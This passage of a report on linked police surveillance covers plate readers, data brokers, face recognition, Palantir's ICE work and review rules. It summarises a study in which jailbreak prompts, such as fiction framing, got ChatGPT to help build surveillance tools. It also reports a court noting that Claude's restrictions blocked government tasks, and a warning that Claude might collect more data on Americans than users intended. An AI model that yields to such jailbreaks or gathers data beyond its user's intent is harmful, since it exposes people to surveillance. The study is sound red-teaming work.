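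Police would lose some cases if plate reader data had to be deleted quickly. *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* (Crocker, 2026) describes a series of robberies around Cleveland in which investigators knew the make, model and color of the robber's car but not its plate. They searched two plate reader databases and found a car that had been near the robberies. If the data had been deleted after three minutes, the search would have found nothing. A seven-day limit might have left them enough data, depending on how quickly they searched.

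Shortening retention does little to stop a persistent stalker unless the limit is very short. The Braselton chief sometimes searched dozens of times a week, so a seven-day limit would hardly have slowed him. Even a three-minute limit would leave some room for abuse, because hot lists would still work. A Florida deputy put a young actress on a hot list in a competing plate reader tool and, according to a police report, nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her.

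### Cities that left

Many cities have given up on fixing the settings and ended their contracts. Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The Institute for Justice counted more than 100 jurisdictions that had canceled contracts with any plate reader company, as The Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026) reported in September. The state governments of Texas and Florida have also restricted the use of Flock, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*.

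Larger cities followed in the autumn. A San Diego council committee voted in October to end the city's contract, according to KOGO News' *City Council Votes To End Flock Camera Contract* (2026). The full council then voted unanimously to shut off the cameras, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026). Columbus, Ohio, will let its contract expire on December 25, and its council president cited broken public trust, according to Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026).

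Flock says that new city partnerships in 2026 have outnumbered nonrenewals by about 10 to 1. Secure Justice counted 165 cancellations in roughly the first eight months of the year. If both figures were right and measured the same thing, Flock would have signed about 1,650 new cities in that time, which would be a lot for a company with 5,000 to 6,000 communities in total. Flock has not disclosed how many it signed. It may be counting only contracts that expired, not those that cities ended early.

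Canceling a contract does not always remove the cameras promptly. Plymouth ended its contract with Flock after the system wrongly flagged a car that a journalist was driving. *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026) reports that a month later Flock had still not said when it would remove the cameras, so the police chief unplugged them. A city can also replace Flock with another vendor's readers. Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, expects cancellations to weaken the network, because each city that leaves removes its cameras from other agencies' searches. Leaving protects the city's own residents only partly, because readers in the next town still record them whenever they drive through, and their own council has no vote on who may search those records.

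## What do commercial databases and language models add?

A network search shows where a car has been. To learn who drives it, where they live and whom they know, police need records that cameras don't produce. Other government agencies hold some of these records, and data brokers sell many more. Language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, make these records easier to search and much cheaper to read.

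### What data brokers supply

A broker's file on an adult typically lists current and past addresses, phone numbers, relatives, former housemates and vehicles. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which sells CLEAR, compile such files from property deeds, court filings and other public records, and from companies that collected the details from their customers. Other brokers specialize in purchase histories or location records from phone apps.

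Almost every line of the file can serve as a linking key. Plate reads may show that a car spends its nights on one block, and an address list shows who lives there. The list of relatives helps when the registered owner was not driving, as in the hit-and-run case that Axon described. A broker's file can also connect systems that have no key in common. Plate readers record plates and phone companies record phone numbers, so nobody can match the two directly, but a file containing both joins them. If five systems each used a different key, an analyst could not match any two of them directly, but could match all ten pairs with a file that held all five keys.

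Location records from apps usually don't include names. An app may send a phone's position to advertising companies along with an advertising ID, a code that identifies the phone. Brokers gather the points recorded under each code and sell them as traces. Omitting names gives little protection, because a few known places and times are enough to single out most traces, and a phone is usually at its owner's home overnight. These records also cover people on foot, whom plate readers miss. But they are incomplete, since a phone appears only if its owner uses an app that shares location.

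### Buying records

In 2022 EFF and the Associated Press reported that the company Fog Data Science offered police searches of app location records for as little as $7,500 a year. Federal agencies buy such data too. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found in 2023 that Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service had used purchased location data without following their own privacy rules. Nazzaro's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* cites a 404 Media report that Customs and Border Protection also bought data from the online advertising industry.

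Police generally need a warrant to get a phone's location history from the phone company. The government has argued that buying such records from a data broker is legal, while civil liberties groups argue that it violates the Fourth Amendment. Advertisers buy the same data, as the government can fairly point out, but unlike police they cannot arrest anyone, and people who share their location with a weather app have not thereby agreed to share it with police.

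Agencies also pass records to one another. Nazzaro describes how ICE receives taxpayer data from the Internal Revenue Service, Medicaid data from the health department and passenger information from airport security. Refusing to share these details is harder than deleting an app, because people have to provide them to pay tax, get medical care or board a plane. The transfers are function creep as well as aggregation, since patients did not give the government their addresses for immigration enforcement.

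### Nova and the stolen data

Flock Safety's Nova platform combines some of these records with plate reads. Flock markets it as a way for an agency to search its own case files, dispatch records and plate reads in one place. In May 2025, 404 Media reported, based on leaked internal material, that Flock also intended to add people-search databases and data stolen in breaches, so that an officer could "jump from LPR to person", meaning from a plate read to a named individual.

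In 2021, thieves stole customers' plate numbers, email addresses and phone numbers from the parking app ParkMobile. Anyone with a copy of the stolen data can find contact details for many plates without going to the motor vehicle department, where the law limits access to records.

Some Flock employees questioned the plan internally. Soon after the report, Flock announced that Nova would not supply data from the dark web, the hidden part of the internet where criminals trade stolen files. One argument for using such data is that criminals already have it and a fraud detective might use it to catch them. But the people in it are crime victims who cannot correct or delete their records. Flock's decision covered only stolen data. A company can buy many of the same links from a broker, and Flock's OS Investigate tool, described earlier, can draw on broker data.

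### Clearview AI

Clearview AI built its own face recognition gallery by copying photographs from websites and social media, so it does not depend on government galleries. Several years ago, the company claimed to have 10 billion images. A match links to the page where the photograph appeared, which may give the person's name, workplace or friends. A face from a street camera can therefore lead an officer to text on the open web, even if police have no file on the person.

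In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) call the legality of this copying uncertain and the system's overall reliability unclear. Reliability is especially important because the gallery is so large. At the error rate in the earlier example, a search of 10 billion images would return a million false candidates. Clearview therefore has to require much closer matches, so an innocent person who is wrongly matched will look very much like the suspect. In late 2022, police in Georgia jailed Randal Quran Reid for nearly a week over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The New York Times reported that a Louisiana sheriff's office had relied on a Clearview match.

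In 2022 Clearview settled an ACLU lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling its face database to most private companies nationwide, and to Illinois police for five years. Police elsewhere could still buy access, as Cobb County did, and ICE has bought it too.

### Palantir and immigration enforcement

Palantir sells software that lets an organization join and search databases it already has. The company has worked with ICE since 2014. In April 2025 it won a contract worth almost $30 million to develop a system called ImmigrationOS, according to TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations*. ICE wanted help with "targeting and enforcement prioritization", finding physical locations and tracking logistics.

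Two sets of government documents from 2026 show the work growing. In August, *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) described procurement records in which ICE planned to spend millions more on LexisNexis data that it could load into a Palantir platform. The division that carries out deportations would be among the users. On October 7, ICE published a justification for moving its system for tracking visa screening to Foundry, Palantir's general data platform. According to *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026), the agency dropped a planned competition between vendors and gave no price, schedule or reason for choosing Palantir. Tang adds that a 2022 audit of the visa records is still unresolved, so any errors in them could move to the new platform.

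Procurement documents record what an agency buys and why, but the public depends on leaks and interviews to learn how officers use it. In January 2026, 404 Media revealed ELITE, an app Palantir made to help ICE choose neighborhoods for operations. The outlet reported, based on an internal user guide, that some of the app's addresses came from the health department. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that ELITE compiles dossiers on people, puts them on lists and a map, and attaches a "confidence score" to the information. Five ICE officials said the app comes installed on every deportation officer's phone. One recently hired officer said new officers could use it before passing a full background check.

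These accounts come from anonymous officials, and neither the department nor Palantir answered Loftus's questions. But the five officials work in different regions, and the LexisNexis purchase fits their description of an app that combines government and commercial data. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Loftus on the record that ELITE had skipped the usual privacy checks.

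The confidence score could matter a good deal to people who have never come to ICE's attention. If a score of 80 means that an address is right 80% of the time, officers who visited 100 such addresses would go to about 20 wrong homes. If the score only counts how many databases agree, addresses copied from one database to another would inflate it.

### What language models change

Ordinary search software requires users to enter specific details, such as a plate number or a date. Video analytics made searches slightly more flexible by adding categories such as vehicle type or shirt color. With a language model, users can type a question or description in everyday words, as Ring owners do when they search their own recordings. Palantir advertises the same ability for MetaConstellation, a platform that combines satellite, radar and social media data for military users. Wood and colleagues,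 who describe the platform, caution that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without checking it.

Plain-language search lets officers search databases without special training. It also makes approval harder, because a council can ask whether a platform includes face recognition or searches by clothing color, but it cannot list in advance every description that someone might type. A search for a bumper sticker could help a hit-and-run investigation or pick out supporters of a political campaign.

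Language models can also match records that share no field. A database can join two tables by phone number, but a witness statement, a complaint and a social media post have no columns. A model can link them if all three mention a nurse who recently moved from Ohio and restores motorcycles. This weakens the check suggested earlier, in which an official estimates the effect of joining two databases by comparing their columns, because free text may contain details that nobody recognized as a way to link records.

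In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested whether language models could identify people who post under pseudonyms. When they required nine out of ten identifications to be right, the models correctly identified 68% of the people in the best result, while the best older method identified almost none. For 1,000 people, that would mean about 680 correct names and 75 wrong ones. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Nazzaro that such models do work that would take a dedicated investigator hours. The researchers could only test people whose identity they could verify, and people with more to hide may be harder to identify. The 75 wrong names would also be a serious problem in police work, since each belongs to a real person.

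The lower cost of reading files also changes whom police can examine. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to read one person's file. Reading the files of all 200,000 car owners in the invented city would take 100 analysts about a year, so police would read only those of suspects. If a model could read each file for ten cents, reading all of them would cost $20,000. Police could then examine everyone first and decide afterward who is a suspect. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Nazzaro that profiling millions of Americans used to be computationally impractical but no longer is. Screening everyone would also produce the false alarms described earlier.

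### ChatGPT as a surveillance assistant

Language models can also explain how to build surveillance systems. In February 2025, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that it linked to China. Their users had asked the chatbot to fix code for a tool that monitored social media for human rights demonstrations. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested how readily ChatGPT gives this kind of help.

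Hussain wrote 110 prompts, with drafting help from another language model, and sent them to ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. Half were plain requests an ordinary user might make, and half were jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safeguards, for example by presenting the request as fiction. Hussain read every response and recorded whether it gave substantive help, whether it mentioned legal or ethical concerns, whether it suggested a lawful alternative, and whether it refused but still supplied something harmful.

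ChatGPT gave substantive help in 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks (73%). Of the 40 jailbreak responses that helped, 35 contained neither a warning nor an alternative. The results varied by category:

| What the prompts asked for | Prompts | Substantive answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several surveillance capabilities combined | 12 | 11 | 91.7% |
| Physical infrastructure, such as camera networks | 15 | 12 | 80.0% |
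| Profiling or locating individuals | 17 | 12 | 70.6% |
| Inferring private traits, such as health | 16 | 11 | 68.8% |
| Surveillance code | 17 | 11 | 64.7% |
| Automated monitoring with little human review | 15 | 8 | 53.3% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 8 | 44.4% |

The combined prompts joined capabilities such as face recognition and social scoring in one request. Hussain concludes that the model consistently failed to recognize the added risk of combining individually harmless parts. That would be the same failure as in the approval of surveillance systems, but 12 prompts are too few to establish it. One more refusal would have lowered the share of substantive answers to 83%, close to the figure for infrastructure. Hussain also ran each prompt only once. If the category made no difference, 12 responses drawn at random from the 110 would include at least 11 substantive answers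 about 4% of the time, and the seven categories gave seven chances for such a result.

The combined prompts may also have succeeded because of their wording, since Hussain did not test the same request with one capability and then with several. In one example, ChatGPT described how an undemocratic government could suppress protests, which is closer to what a newspaper might print than to a plan for building a surveillance system. Hussain developed the prompts by trial and error and warns that the rates describe this set of prompts, not the model in general. One person scored the answers, although two language models given the same task agreed with the scores 84.5% to 95.5% of the time. OpenAI's website did not disclose which version of the model was answering, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

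Hussain accepts that much of the advice is already in manuals and forums, and that a skilled engineer could manage without it. The added risk is that a chatbot can gather the scattered advice and adapt it to the user's situation, which would mostly help less skilled people. The study did not compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search, so it cannot show how much difference this makes. A surveillance system also needs data and software as well as instructions. A small police force with a data broker subscription and a plate reader contract already has the data, and its vendors supply the software.

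### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the same concern about combining data was at issue in a contract dispute. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had supplied US defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

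Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He said powerful AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up. A contract that allowed every lawful use would therefore allow it too. Anthropic also raised a reliability concern in emails to the department, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

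Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and was asking only to use the model for all lawful purposes, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said that the Pentagon was not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a company holding a veto over military decisions.

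Parnell's reply did not answer Amodei's argument, because analyzing purchased data may itself be a lawful purpose. If the Pentagon did not want to analyze such data, it could have accepted the restriction and lost little. But it still had a reason to refuse, because contract terms can be ambiguous. The two sides did come to disagree about whether Anthropic's terms covered an overseas military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but a commander may not want to depend on such assurances. Even if accepted, the restriction would have given Americans limited protection, because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce its terms technically. It would have had to rely on the Pentagon to comply.

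Press reports suggest that purchased data was the main obstacle to an agreement. People briefed on the talks told the New York Times that Michael wanted permission to collect and analyze commercial bulk data on Americans, including location and web browsing records. They said that Anthropic would have let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but wanted a binding promise that it would not be used on commercial data. Anthropic's position was consistent, because a special court oversees collection under that law, while no judge has to approve a purchase. The Financial Times also reported that the Pentagon wanted to remove a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". These accounts of private talks don't show that the Pentagon planned to build profiles of Americans. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown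 University, told Nazzaro that this seemed unlikely given the restrictions in US law.

### What followed in contracts and in court

On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Within hours, OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon. After a backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced new terms that barred the department from intentionally using the company's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. The new terms also kept the systems from the department's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency.

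OpenAI's published wording also bans tracking people through commercially acquired personal data, so on paper OpenAI obtained a version of the protection Anthropic had sought. But the ban applies to intentional surveillance, and people could disagree about whether an analyst who searches a large purchased dataset for foreign suspects is intentionally monitoring the Americans in it. Hegseth had ordered in January that all department contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision, so a laboratory that wants further limits has to negotiate for them.

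Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. She added that the department was free to choose another vendor.

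On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. The judges held, two to one, that the department had ample grounds for excluding Claude (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's support for AI regulation. It also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. In the incident the government stressed in California, the users were using the ordinary commercial version. On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

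The rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses to help it, and neither court decided whether the government may use AI to assemble purchased records into profiles of Americans. Amodei has said that Congress should decide that underlying question. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required agencies to get a warrant before buying personal data from brokers, but the Senate did not take it up. Such a law would restrict one source of data, but it would not stop an agency from using a language model on records it already holds or receives from other agencies.

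## Who approves each part, and why does the combination escape review?

Officials in the United States and Europe review surveillance tools in several ways, and some reviews are thorough. The unit of review, meaning what an official examines, is usually one product, one purchase or one agency's use of data. Connecting two approved systems may involve no new product or spending, so often nothing prompts a review.

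### Purchases

The most common check is budget approval, in which a city manager or council decides whether to fund a police department's contract. But Norfolk's police signed a contract for plate readers months before their chief first spoke to the council about them, and the readers that other owners shared for free added nothing to the budget. Lawrence's commissioners did vote on Fusus, but a commissioner with doubts about it would probably have had to delay the whole consolidated contract.

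### Local surveillance ordinances

Some cities require a separate approval for surveillance. Under Seattle's ordinance, which took effect in September 2017, a department must write a Surveillance Impact Report on each technology, and the city council must approve a new technology before the department acquires it. A community working group adds its own assessment of privacy and civil liberties. The city also had to review 28 technologies it already used, and it finished those reviews in 2024, according to Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025).

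Seattle treats the platform as a separate technology. In October 2024 the council approved one report on police street cameras and another on the real-time crime center's software. Because officials did examine the software that joins the systems, Seattle is a hard test for the idea that combinations escape review.

San Francisco also required approval first until its voters passed Proposition E in March 2024. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, police may now acquire and use a surveillance technology as long as they submit a policy for it within a year. They may keep using it after that unless the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, votes to disapprove the policy. They need no new approval for a technology that complies with a policy the board has already passed. Under the code's *Public Safety Camera Ordinance*, cameras that the police chief approves after a community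 meeting are exempt from the surveillance ordinance.

The city's drones, mobile camera units, plate readers and street cameras all feed one police center, according to Xpress Magazine. Police could connect a new source to the center and use it for a year before the supervisors receive a policy. The supervisors would then be voting on whether to take away a tool that detectives already use.

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires disclosure but gives the council no vote. Police must publish an impact and use policy for their surveillance technologies, and the city's inspector general for the police audits these policies every year. The first audit found that police had largely complied, but that grouping several technologies under one policy could let them deploy new tools without informing City Hall, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses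 obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys*.

In 2023 police introduced five more tools. The inspector general's office (OIG-NYPD) lists a remotely operated robot called Digidog and an augmented reality phone app among them. Police put Digidog under their existing policy for "situational awareness cameras". The inspector general found this grouping "overly expansive", City & State (2024) reported, but accepted it for K5, a security robot the office considered substantially similar to the cameras the policy already covered.

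Grouping several tools in one policy doesn't necessarily solve the problem of reviewing them one at a time. A policy for a category describes what its members have in common, so a robot and a camera can share one without anyone considering what they can do together.

### Reading one assessment closely

Seattle's ordinance also requires a yearly equity assessment, in which staff consider whether surveillance affects some communities more than others. The 2025 edition has a separate entry for each technology. The entry on the transportation department's 362 traffic cameras compares neighborhoods by measures such as cameras per mile of main road. On busy streets and frequent transit routes, the most disadvantaged neighborhoods have more cameras. Staff acknowledge that more coverage means more surveillance and that third parties may record the feeds, but they chose their measures to show how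 well the department can monitor traffic and respond to incidents.

The entry does not mention the police, although the same document records elsewhere that the council voted on September 9, 2025, to let the crime center take in traffic cameras (Sundberg, 2026, *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities*). Once police can watch the cameras, the comparison between neighborhoods means something different. A high number of cameras in poor neighborhoods may be good traffic service, but it also puts the people who live there under more police surveillance.

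The entry on plate readers has a similar gap. It covers the installation of readers in 360 patrol cars, the requirement that officers verify a match before acting on it, and the even distribution of the cars across precincts. Axios' *Seattle expands real-time surveillance tools* (2025) described how the reads also flowed into the crime center's live map, together with 911 calls, officers' locations and camera feeds, but the entry does not mention this. Police stopped using the readers in 2026 after a Washington State law limited them.

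Reviews can also be accurate but out of date. *2024 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Bland and Thakorlal, 2025) examined the traffic cameras for the city auditor and described them as a tool for monitoring traffic conditions. It came out three weeks after the council voted to give the cameras a second use, but it covered 2024, before that vote.

In September 2026 Seattle's inspector general reviewed the police cameras, plate readers and crime center software together. Police and city leaders "did not sufficiently consider integration of private cameras" when they developed and approved the original impact reports, according to the passage quoted by the activist news site Through the Static in *OIG analysis of Seattle's surveillance systems finds gaps in guardrails* (2026). By the time of the review, 23 private cameras could stream live to the center and another 893 were registered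 with it, according to KIRO 7's *New report finds Seattle police camera network larger than previously reported* (2026). The inspector general wants police to adopt rules for private cameras by March 2027.

The review also found no sign of improper sharing, and 98% of the clips that analysts saved in 2025 related to high-priority calls or to serious or violent crime. But that figure leaves out footage they watched without saving. The software let analysts watch cameras without giving a reason, so the city could not check whether they obeyed its ban on proactive surveillance.

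Seattle then got a review of the crime center as a whole. In March 2025, the Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, had offered to explore one and warned that such centers heighten concerns about privacy and misuse by bringing tools and data together (Policing Project, 2025). Its audit came out in November 2026, about 18 months after police started using the center. The audit found gaps in privacy protection, data retention and oversight but took no position on whether the center should continue or expand, according to KIRO 7's *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle's Real-Time Crime Center* (2026).

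### Federal agencies

Under the E-Government Act of 2002, US federal agencies must carry out a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy information technology that handles identifiable information about the public. Each assessment covers one information system, but the White House budget office's 2003 guidance, memo M-03-22, also covers some connections. It tells agencies to assess a system again when they merge databases or match them with others, start sharing data with other agencies in significant new ways, or systematically add purchased records to a system.

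The guidance exempts officials who only occasionally query a commercial database with existing technology. An officer who looks people up one by one in a data broker's service adds no database to a federal system, even if the whole office looks up thousands of people a month. The rule also works only if agencies follow it. As the previous section described, a former senior official said that ICE's ELITE app had skipped the usual privacy checks.

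The same office issued newer rules on artificial intelligence, memo M-25-21, in April 2025. They require extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or other significant effect. Examples include some law enforcement uses. Agencies had 365 days to document safeguards such as testing before use, monitoring and human oversight. They can waive requirements but must report and publicly disclose the waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

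The phrase "a principal basis" fits software that scores an applicant or names a suspect better than it fits a chain of systems. Suppose a plate read leads to an address, a broker's file lists the relatives who live there, a language model ranks them, and an officer decides whom to visit. The agency could argue that none of these outputs was a principal basis for the visit, since each only supplied a lead for the next step. The memo also binds only federal agencies, so it would not have applied to Norfolk's police.

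### The Computer Matching Act

One American law does require review of the link itself. Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988 to strengthen oversight of programs in which agencies compare people's records by computer (Ortiz 2022, *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*). Before a match covered by the Act, the agencies must sign a written agreement that states the purpose and legal authority, the records involved, the results they expect, and how they will verify and eventually destroy the data. The agreement lasts up to 18 months, and the agencies can renew it for up to a year if the program has not changed.

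Each agency must also have a Data Integrity Board, made up of senior officials and the agency's inspector general, to review the agreements. People get a chance to correct the information before the government denies or stops their benefits because of a match, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights*.

This law covers very little connected surveillance, though a version written for police would do much to bring it under review. The Act applies to matches that check eligibility for federal benefits, recover money owed under benefit programs, or compare federal personnel and payroll records. It excludes matches that a criminal law enforcement agency runs to gather evidence against a named person after it has opened an investigation. A benefit applicant whose records don't agree can therefore dispute the result under the Act, but a driver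 whom police find by combining license plate reads with a data broker's file cannot. The Act probably doesn't cover the transfer of Medicaid data to ICE either, if ICE uses the records to locate people rather than to check their benefits.

The Act was also designed for large comparisons that officials plan in advance. A separate agreement for each comparison is practical for a yearly check of benefit rolls against payrolls, but it would not be for a crime center analyst who joins five sources in ten minutes, unless the agreement covered the standing connection between the sources.

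### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies and most public bodies, requires an organization to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. Each assessment covers one processing operation, or a set of similar ones, that the organization controls. Police investigations fall under a separate 2016 directive, which has a similar requirement but leaves out the GDPR's list of cases that always need an assessment, such as large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area.

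In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities agreed on guidelines that list nine criteria for high risk. One is matching or combining datasets, for example when different organizations collected them for different purposes and people would not reasonably expect the combination. Meeting two criteria is usually enough to require an assessment. A platform that joins license plate reads with shop video would meet at least three, because large scale and systematic monitoring are also on the list. No American rule for local police comes as close to identifying the combination of surveillance systems as a risk.

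The guidelines interpret the GDPR, so they carry less weight for police. They also leave the assessment to the organizations, which decide whether the risk is high and need not publish the result. Several organizations may supply data to one platform, and each would examine only what it controls. An organization must consult the data protection authority only if it concludes that a high risk will remain after its safeguards. It must review the assessment when the risk changes, but an official who thinks another camera feed adds nothing new will conclude that the risk has not changed.

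The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, requires transparency for others and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. Police may not use live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding abduction victims or suspects in serious crimes. Searching recorded video for a face is high-risk, and so is AI that profiles people during an investigation. A plate is not a biometric feature, so a system that only reads plates would probably not be high-risk. Convoy analysis might be, since it evaluates people's movements.

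A system's risk class depends on the purpose its provider intends. If a vendor sells an AI platform for profiling suspects, the whole platform is high-risk. But if police connect a plate reader, a video search tool and a broker's database themselves, nobody has to classify the result unless one of the parts has a purpose listed as high-risk or police give it one.

The Act does address links in one place, by requiring providers of high-risk systems to document how a system can interact with other software. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. They must describe who may be harmed, how, and what human oversight there will be, and update the assessment when these facts change. A police force could use this assessment to examine a whole platform, but it does not have to yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties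 to December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Changes that add capability after approval

Once each part has its approval, police can gain capability through changes that look minor to the people who make them.

A software update can add a new kind of search to cameras that a city approved years earlier. In Seattle, the Policing Project's audit found unlogged AI searches, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026). The city's ordinance requires the council to vote on any change to the purpose or manner in which police may use a technology, so a new search function would need a vote if officials treated it as such a change. But the working group does not have to write another privacy assessment, and did not have to when the council expanded the cameras and the crime center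 in 2025.

New York's police must publish an addendum to the existing policy when they enhance a tool, but their drone policy left out features such as mapping and a device that can smash glass, according to amNewYork. The EU's AI Act requires a provider to check a high-risk system again after a substantial modification, but a change that the provider planned from the start and covered in its original check does not count as substantial.

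Adding a sharing partner often takes only a change in a vendor's settings, as it did in Mountain View. Among American rules, state limits on plate data are the most likely to prevent new sharing, while local reviews tend to discover it afterward. Seattle's inspector general reviews data sharing every year, and one of two city reviews released in autumn 2026 found that federal agencies had access to the traffic cameras' data. Some recipients don't need an arrangement with the city, because anyone can file a public records request for Seattle's footage, anonymously and without giving a reason, as Barnett (2026) reported from the audit in *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle*. In Europe, passing data to a new recipient needs a separate legal basis, and police may have to revise their assessment.

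City councils don't vote when a private camera joins a platform. Seattle's review process missed this for almost two years, although the ordinance was among the strictest in the country and the software was made to connect such cameras. The Urbanist reported that the police captain in charge wanted the center to have footage from as many sources as possible. San Francisco's code has no obvious check either, because police can argue that a camera fits a policy the board has already approved.

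Buying a platform is the easiest change to catch, since it involves a vendor, a price and usually a contract. Seattle required an impact report for its crime center software, New York's police publish a policy for their Domain Awareness System, and Columbia, Missouri, voted a platform down. These decisions cover the sources and functions the platform has at the time.

None of these approvals covers a merger between vendors. When Axon bought Fusus, a city that stored its evidence with Axon and watched live video through Fusus now had one company providing both, even if neither contract had changed. Competition authorities may examine such a deal, but they look mainly at its effect on the market, though they can also consider data. In 2020 the European Commission let Google buy Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, only after Google promised to keep users' health data out of its advertising.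 The promise protected people from one use of combined data, and it depended on the deal being large enough to interest the Commission.

Mergers and bundling also make a city's choice of vendor a weaker safeguard. Seattle's mayor, Katie Wilson, has stressed that the city uses Axon, not Flock Safety. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project told Barnett that neither company is better and that both are adopting similar business models.

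### Would reviewing links stall useful tools?

Officials object that more review would delay tools that police need, and Seattle's record supports this objection. The city took about seven years to complete its first 28 reports, or about four a year. In 2024 it cut the list to 12 technologies, partly by dropping retired ones and partly by applying its criteria differently. Twelve technologies can form 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2). At four reports a year, reporting on every pair would take more than 16 years, and combinations of three or more would take longer still. Seattle Information Technology adds that departments already struggle to find staff to collect equity data, and it would like the council to rethink the ordinance to make approvals more efficient.

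But many pairs hardly need a report. Police phone recordings and heat-sensing helicopter cameras, for example, share no obvious key for linking their records. One report can also cover several systems, as the inspector general's 23-page review did for police cameras, plate readers and the crime center software. Reviewing a connection in advance doesn't slow police down once the connection is in place. If a city has decided that analysts may search plate reads and camera video together, they can do so in a kidnapping as fast as the software allows. The review does delay the launch, and the harm from that delay depends on how much the tool helps.

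In Seattle, the audit found "thin" evidence that surveillance of everyone in a public place helps police solve or prevent crime. According to police statistics, the crime center assisted in 17 homicide cases in 2025 and helped close 10. But police counted any action by an analyst as assistance, even checking a single camera that showed nothing useful. Wilson acknowledged that no one had run a controlled experiment. She argued that police are short of staff and that, from what officers and analysts had told her, the cameras are an efficient use of the city's resources. On November 10, 2026, the day after the audit came out, she let a paused expansion of the cameras go ahead with some of the recommended safeguards.

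Wilson did not adopt the audit's most ambitious recommendation, that police should need a warrant to search footage to reconstruct a person's past movements. She said police don't use the crime center that way, and a police spokesman said following someone from camera to camera would be cumbersome with the current technology. If so, a warrant rule would hardly affect police work today. It would start to matter once a software update made such tracking easy, but the council would vote on that update only if someone at the city first recognized it as a change that called for a vote.

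## Do courts judge one tool or the whole network?

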